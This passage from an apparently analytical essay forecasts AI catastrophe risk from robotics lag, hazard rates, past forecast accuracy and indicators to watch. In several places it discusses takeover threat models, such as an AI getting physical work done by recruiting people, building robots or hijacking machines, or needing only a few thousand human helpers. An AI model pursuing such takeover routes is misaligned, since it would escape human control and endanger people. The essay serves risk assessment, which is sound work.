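Six more years of lag reduce the probability by ten percentage points. But if robots never become capable, the probability is still 9.5%, because the hazard that doesn't depend on robots remains.

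There is no established way to choose the rates. One check is to convert existing forecasts into yearly rates. The experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. Spread evenly over 78 years, that is about 0.16% a year (−ln 0.88 ÷ 78), far below the invented rates. But the experts may have expected most of the danger to come late in that period, so the average is a poor guide to the danger just after a threshold. The rates must also match the outcome being forecast.

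The same invented rates give different probabilities when applied to different forecasters' published dates. Cotra's medians put research parity at about 2030.0 and production parity at about 2032.5. If we treat production parity as the arrival of capable robots, the exposure is 0.25 and the probability is 22%. Greenblatt's medians give about 18%.

If we take mid-2027 as the AI Futures Project's date for the threshold, the probability by 2040 is 28% if capable robots follow two and a half years later. It is 12% if robot bodies are the main bottleneck and capable robots do not arrive until 2046. Uncertainty about robot bodies changes the probability more than replacing Cotra's dates with Greenblatt's does.

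These calculations use single dates to show how the model works, but a real forecast needs a range. For example, using Erdil's 2040 median for full automation as *C* would give no risk before 2040, even though that median means a 50% chance of full automation before then. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) accounts for uncertainty by running its model 40 times with different values drawn for the uncertain inputs. In most runs, AI automates 99% of AI research by the early to mid-2030s. A forecaster could repeat the risk calculation with different inputs in the same way and average the resulting probabilities.

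Averaging the lags instead of the probabilities can give a wrong answer. Suppose the lag is equally likely to be 2 or 20 years. With the rates from the example, the probability is 23% for the shorter lag and 9.5% for the longer one, for an average of 16%. Using the average lag of 11 years gives only 9.5%, because it puts capable robots after 2040 and leaves out the case in which they arrive quickly.

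### Changing the assumptions

The table changes one assumption at a time. In the preparation case, people use the lag to improve security and shutdown plans. Four years of this work permanently halves both hazard rates, but a two-year lag is too short to achieve that.

| Assumption | 2-year lag | 8-year lag | No capable robots by the final year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 23% | 13% | 9.5% |
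| People use the lag to prepare | 23% | 8.6% | 6.8% |
| Robot-free hazard of 5% a year | 48% | 42% | 39% |
| Final year of 2060 | 58% | 52% | 26% |

If people prepare, the difference between the short and long lags grows from about 10 percentage points to 14. Preparation also matters more over a longer period. By 2060, an 8-year lag without preparation reduces the probability only from 58% to 52%, because most of the danger comes after the robots arrive. With preparation, the probability falls to 32%. A forecast that ends soon after robots are expected to arrive can therefore make a delay look like a lasting reduction in risk.

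The length of the robotics lag matters less when the robot-free hazard is higher. Lengthening the lag from two to eight years reduces the total risk up to 2040 by more than two-fifths if that hazard is 1% a year, but by only about a seventh if it is 5%. This is one reason slow progress in robotics may not reassure a forecaster who expects AI to take over through human workers.

The hazard may also be concentrated in a short period. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. This warning is not a probability. If a forecaster responded to it by assuming a robot-free hazard of 10% in the first year and 1% a year afterwards, the probability by 2040 would be 30% with a 2-year lag and 21% with an 8-year lag. In both cases, the higher first-year hazard would have passed before robots became capable.

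A long lag could increase the later danger if a more capable AI directed the robot build-up. In the original example, for the total risk by 2040 to be as high after an 8-year lag as after a 2-year lag, the additional hazard after the longer lag would have to be 8% a year, four times the assumed rate (0.10 + 2 × 0.08 = 0.26). Over a longer period, a smaller increase would be enough because the higher rate would apply for more years.

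### Errors in combining probabilities

Using one AGI date for every catastrophe can double the estimated probability or cut it by more than half. In the example with an 8-year lag, the correct probability is 13%. If a forecaster started both hazards in 2030, when AI could do the mental work, the answer would be 26%. Starting both in 2038, when robots became capable, would give 6%.

Forecasters also go wrong by treating related dates as independent. Suppose research parity is equally likely to come in 2028 or 2036, and the robotics lag is equally likely to be 2 or 8 years. If the lag is independent of the parity date, the chance of capable robots by 2031 is 25%. If parity in 2028 always brings the 2-year lag, the chance is 50%, because capable robots then arrive in 2030 whenever parity comes in 2028.

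Greenblatt expects that if AI comes late, it may arrive after capable robots, which can shift the result in the other direction. Suppose top-expert-dominating AI comes in 2028 or 2036, while robots become capable in 2034 either way. The lag is then 6 years or minus 2, for an average of 2. Applying the average lag to both cases would put capable robots in 2030 in the early case. With the original hazard rates, that gives a 6.5% probability of catastrophe by 2034, compared with 2.9% if each date keeps its own lag. By 2040, the two probabilities are much closer, at 18% and 16%, because the average lag also understates the danger in the late case.

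Another error is to multiply the probabilities of several methods when only one of them has to work. Suppose an AI system attempting a takeover could get physical work done by recruiting people, building robots or hijacking existing machines, and that these methods have independent chances of success of 40%, 30% and 20%. Multiplying them gives 2.4%, which is the chance that all three would work. The AI needs only one, and the chance that at least one works is 66% (1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8).

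Even 66% may be too high, because the methods could fail together. For example, good security might block both hijacking and recruitment. If the less likely methods worked only when recruitment also did, the chance that at least one method worked would be 40%. Forecasters therefore need to judge how likely the methods are to succeed or fail together before combining their probabilities.

Probabilities can be multiplied when a plan needs every step, as in RAND's four conditions for AI to cause human extinction, but each probability must assume the earlier conditions have been met. Four independent conditions with a 50% chance each give about 6%. If the first has a 50% chance and each later one has an 80% chance once the earlier ones are met, the result is 26% (0.5 × 0.8³). An AI able to take control of dangerous physical systems might also be good at deceiving people, so assuming independence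 without checking could understate the risk.

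## Correcting the forecast for past errors and new evidence

If people usually expect AI too late and robots too early, a forecaster who accepts both sets of dates will underestimate how far robotics will lag behind AI. Past forecasts partly show this pattern, but their errors depend heavily on who made the forecast and what it was about.

### The record on cognitive progress

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

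| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most members of a forecasting panel | AI completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
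| Todd, August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| *AI 2027* | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

The researchers' median forecast for mathematics was 28 years too late. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027.

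Todd gives two reasons for forecasting too little progress. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and it was unclear whether that would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd misread low scores. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points a year gives 12% after four more years, but doubling every year gives 64%.

People who already expected rapid progress made smaller errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for a cybersecurity test (62%, against an actual 82%) and too high for a software test (88%, against 81%). They also expected three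 leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected them later, so a good one-year record doesn't show whose long-range date to trust. Expertise doesn't settle that question either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament.

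The choice of predictions can even reverse the apparent bias. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades only the most prominent public claims. Four of the five it had settled by August were misses, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A forecaster who looked only at that list would conclude that people expect AI advances too soon.

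### The record on robotics

Rodney Brooks has the longest forecasting record in robotics. He made dated predictions in 2018 and has scored them every year since. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that his predictions held up well but were slightly too optimistic overall, although many readers had thought them very pessimistic.

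In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) scored the last of his predictions dated before 2030. Two of them were about robots. He had predicted that before 2028 nobody would deploy a robot that could help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, or one that could carry a package from a van to inside a front door. He marked both predictions as correct in mid-2026, 18 months early, because he had seen no solid demonstration of either robot. He had thought a laboratory might demonstrate the delivery robot as early as 2025.

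These hits are weaker evidence than they seem. "No earlier than 2028" is correct whether the robot arrives in 2029 or never, so a sceptic could get a perfect score by choosing very late dates. Predictions that also give a latest date are a better test. Brooks expected the next big thing in AI to arrive between 2023 and 2027, and large language models filled that role in 2023, the first year of his range. His prediction that dexterous robot hands will be generally available between 2030 and 2040 is still open.

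Companies' promised dates for useful robots have mostly been too early. Understanding AI recalls that in 2016, Lyft's president predicted driverless cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Jensen Huang said in January that humanoids would match human ability in 2026. With less than a month of the year left, they are still far from doing so. It is too early to judge Musk's suggestion that Tesla could sell Optimus to the public by the end of 2027, or another chief executive's claim, cited by Brooks, that the company's humanoids would be in 10% of US households by 2030. That share of households would mean about 13 million robots. An earlier forecast in Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) was that 3.47 million humanoids for housework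 would be sold worldwide before 2031.

Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, is less optimistic than some other robot makers. He said truly versatile humanoids could be five to ten years away if development is slow, according to International Business Times' *Unitree Founder Says Humanoid Robots May Take a Decade* (2026). His caution is more credible because he had a commercial reason to give an earlier date.

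Other robotics forecasts were too slow. In April 2025, RoboticsTomorrow's *Humanoid Robots* (2025) gave a baseline forecast of just over 40,000 humanoids shipped in 2032. By one count, China shipped more than that in the first half of 2026 alone. Roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 "Olympic" robot tasks, and Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of them within three and a half months, which he called "wild". But more than seven months after Holson released a harder list in January 2026, Understanding AI could find no announced solution to any task on it.

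Forecasters have therefore erred in opposite directions to some extent, but the difference between thinking and moving explains only part of this. Some of the contrast is between a successful demonstration and dependable use. Todd's figures mostly concern test scores and revenue, while the missed robot promises concern products that work reliably around people. Robots have also beaten expectations in demonstrations. The fastest robot at Beijing's humanoid games took over 20 seconds to run 100 metres in 2025 and 8.86 seconds in 2026. Most forecasters were also right to expect cognitive AI to have little effect on employment and economic output so far. Revenue is the main exception to this pattern, because people began paying for AI much faster than forecasters expected.

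### How far to adjust a new forecast

A simple way to correct a forecast is to divide how long past events actually took by how long people expected them to take, and multiply the new waiting time by the result. The answer varies greatly with the record chosen:

- Todd expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, at least 4.4 years after the forecast. They reached 94% in about 1.1 years, a ratio of about a quarter.
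- If the panel's forecasts for three-hour tasks also date from August 2025, AI took eight months instead of 16, a ratio of a half.
- Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. Its ratio is therefore between 1.1 and 1.4.

An expected wait of eight years would become two years with the first ratio, four with the second, and nine to eleven with the third. To correct a date, a forecaster should use its source's record on the most similar kind of question.

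Even then, a full correction is usually too large, because many of the misses had the same cause, the faster trend after 2024. They are closer to one error than to a dozen independent ones. A forecaster could make a partial correction by multiplying the predicted wait by the square root of the ratio. With a ratio of a half, an eight-year wait would become 5.7 years (8 × √0.5).

Forecasters may also have corrected their past bias already. Todd's forecasts improved after the two mistakes were corrected at the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. The AI Futures Project moved its dates forward in November. Shortening these newer forecasts again because the old ones were too slow would count the same evidence twice.

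For robots too, adding a further delay for past lateness would be a mistake, because the medians of 2034 and 2046 for capable robots already take into account Waymo's slow development and Brooks's predictions. Past delays may also be a poor guide now that general-purpose language models can control robots, which they could not do when most of the missed promises were made. On Metaculus, the forecast probability that a robot that learns from video will sell for under $20,000 before 2030 rose from 45% in an earlier snapshot to 74% in *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*.

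The records justify moving the dates in older AI forecasts earlier, especially those from superforecasters, and treating company dates for useful humanoid robots as the earliest plausible ones. For forecasts made in late 2026, the records justify widening the range more than moving the median.

### Indicators to watch

New evidence can improve the forecast more than correcting for past errors can. The table shows how six indicators should move the expected date of capable or self-sufficient machines. If the date of the cognitive threshold stays the same, an earlier date for the machines means a shorter robotics lag.

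| Indicator | Moves the date earlier | Moves the date later |
|---|---|---|
| Success in unseen settings | Robots finish most tasks in new places without new training | Each new site or object still needs its own data |
| Quality of robot hands | Jointed hands do fine work in ordinary factories | Only grippers and suction cups improve |
| Time between repairs | Months of full-time work | Days or weeks |
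| Humanoid output and price | Buyers reorder robots for ordinary work as total costs fall | Sales depend on research, shows and subsidies |
| Automation of chip and power production | Plants run for longer with nobody on site | Output grows but the same jobs still need people |
| Number of people AI needs | It falls, and the remaining jobs need less skill | It stays in the millions or requires rare experts |

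Success in unfamiliar settings is the most direct test of whether controllers still limit robots. Figure's humanoids completed 56% of their trials in unfamiliar homes in September, which provides a baseline for later results. Task length also matters. Understanding AI reports that Physical Intelligence's latest model can remember up to 15 minutes of its own actions, whereas rebuilding a car engine takes hours. Metaculus users expect general-purpose robots to build a small house on their own in August 2032. Only 16 people had made that forecast, but the event would be good evidence because building a house combines many skills over a long period.

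Forecasters should track different kinds of robot hands separately. Brooks reports that suction grippers have become much better since 2018 at picking objects from jumbled piles, while jointed hands have improved very slowly. Better suction brings warehouse automation closer but does little for repair work. Cotra and Lee agreed in their debate that hands deserve attention, and Cotra would like a graph of improvement in hands next to one of the production of humanoid robots.

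Brooks gives a benchmark for durability. A Sawyer robot made by his former company had run for 35,236 hours when an Oregon factory shut it down in late 2025, equivalent to four years of nonstop use. Sawyer had no legs, and the total does not show how often it needed repairs. The case that bodies are the bottleneck would be much weaker if a walking humanoid with jointed hands lasted nearly as long at low cost.

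A forecaster should track the cost of each completed task, because the price of a robot is easy to track but can mislead. Bank of America expects the cost of parts for a Chinese humanoid to fall from $35,000 in 2025 to under $17,000 in 2030, and yearly shipments to grow from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, according to Fortune (2026). But the price of a robot has historically been well under half the cost of deploying it, as Understanding AI notes. If the robot accounts for 40% of the cost, halving its price reduces the total by only 20%.

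The length of time that chip factories and power stations can operate, including repairs, with nobody on site would be a better measure of their need for people than growth in output. If a chip factory doubles production with the same engineers, each chip takes less labour, but production still stops when the engineers leave. The number of people AI needs is also a direct measure of takeover risk.

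### Humanoids or any kind of automation

Lee regards humanoids as "a canary in the coal mine". He expects companies to pair specialised machines with human helpers, so he would take rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids as a sign that people will remain essential. If companies could instead put humanoids straight into a growing share of jobs, Lee thinks automation could reach 100% after about a decade. He would also change his mind if the number of humanoids rose rapidly while they were still mediocre.

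Cotra thinks any kind of automation counts if it takes over more of the work of producing AI. She would track this by counting how many people the supply chain still needs. If machines weren't taking over more of that work, she would conclude that progress was slower than she had expected. She accepts that Lee could be right that the last tasks will require humanoids or something more exotic.

Cotra's count is more useful than Lee's sign for forecasting a takeover that relies on a few thousand human helpers, because specialised machines could reduce the need for people to that level without any humanoids. Lee's sign is more useful for forecasting an AI that kills everyone and survives, because the last tasks matter most in that case and the sign is more informative about them.

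To apply Lee's test, it would be more informative to count robots that move from one job to a very different one without anyone redesigning the workplace than to count machines that companies call humanoids. The label would be a poor measure because most of today's humanoid deployments involve a few simple kinds of work, such as packing boxes and folding clothes. Brooks also expects the name to spread to robots with wheels, three arms or suction cups.

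### Updating on a single result

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to a short robotics lag of two years and a 60% chance to a long one of eight years. The forecaster decides in advance to watch whether any household robot completes 90% of its tasks in unfamiliar homes by the end of 2027. This is twice as likely to happen if the lag is short (a 60% chance) as if it is long (a 30% chance).

If a robot succeeds, the new probability of a short lag is:

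(0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.24 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 57%

If no robot succeeds by then, the probability falls to 28% (0.16 ÷ 0.58). Failure is also evidence, and a forecaster who ignores it will drift towards predicting a short lag whatever happens.

The size of the update depends on how much more likely the result is under one lag than the other. Companies would publish impressive videos in either case. If a striking video had a 90% chance of appearing under a short lag and an 80% chance under a long one, seeing it would raise the probability of a short lag only from 40% to 43%.

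Related results should also get less weight than independent ones. A second, independent success that was twice as likely under a short lag as under a long one would raise the probability from 57% to 73%. But if the second robot used the same controller as the first, its success might be almost certain under either lag, and the probability should stay near 57%.

The forecaster then recalculates the risk using the new belief. With the invented hazard rates used earlier, the probability of catastrophe by 2040 was 23% for a two-year lag and 13% for an eight-year lag. A 40% belief in the two-year lag gives an average of 17%, and a 57% belief gives 19%. The test result therefore raises belief in the shorter lag by 17 percentage points but the total risk by only two, because much of the risk in that example does not depend on robots.
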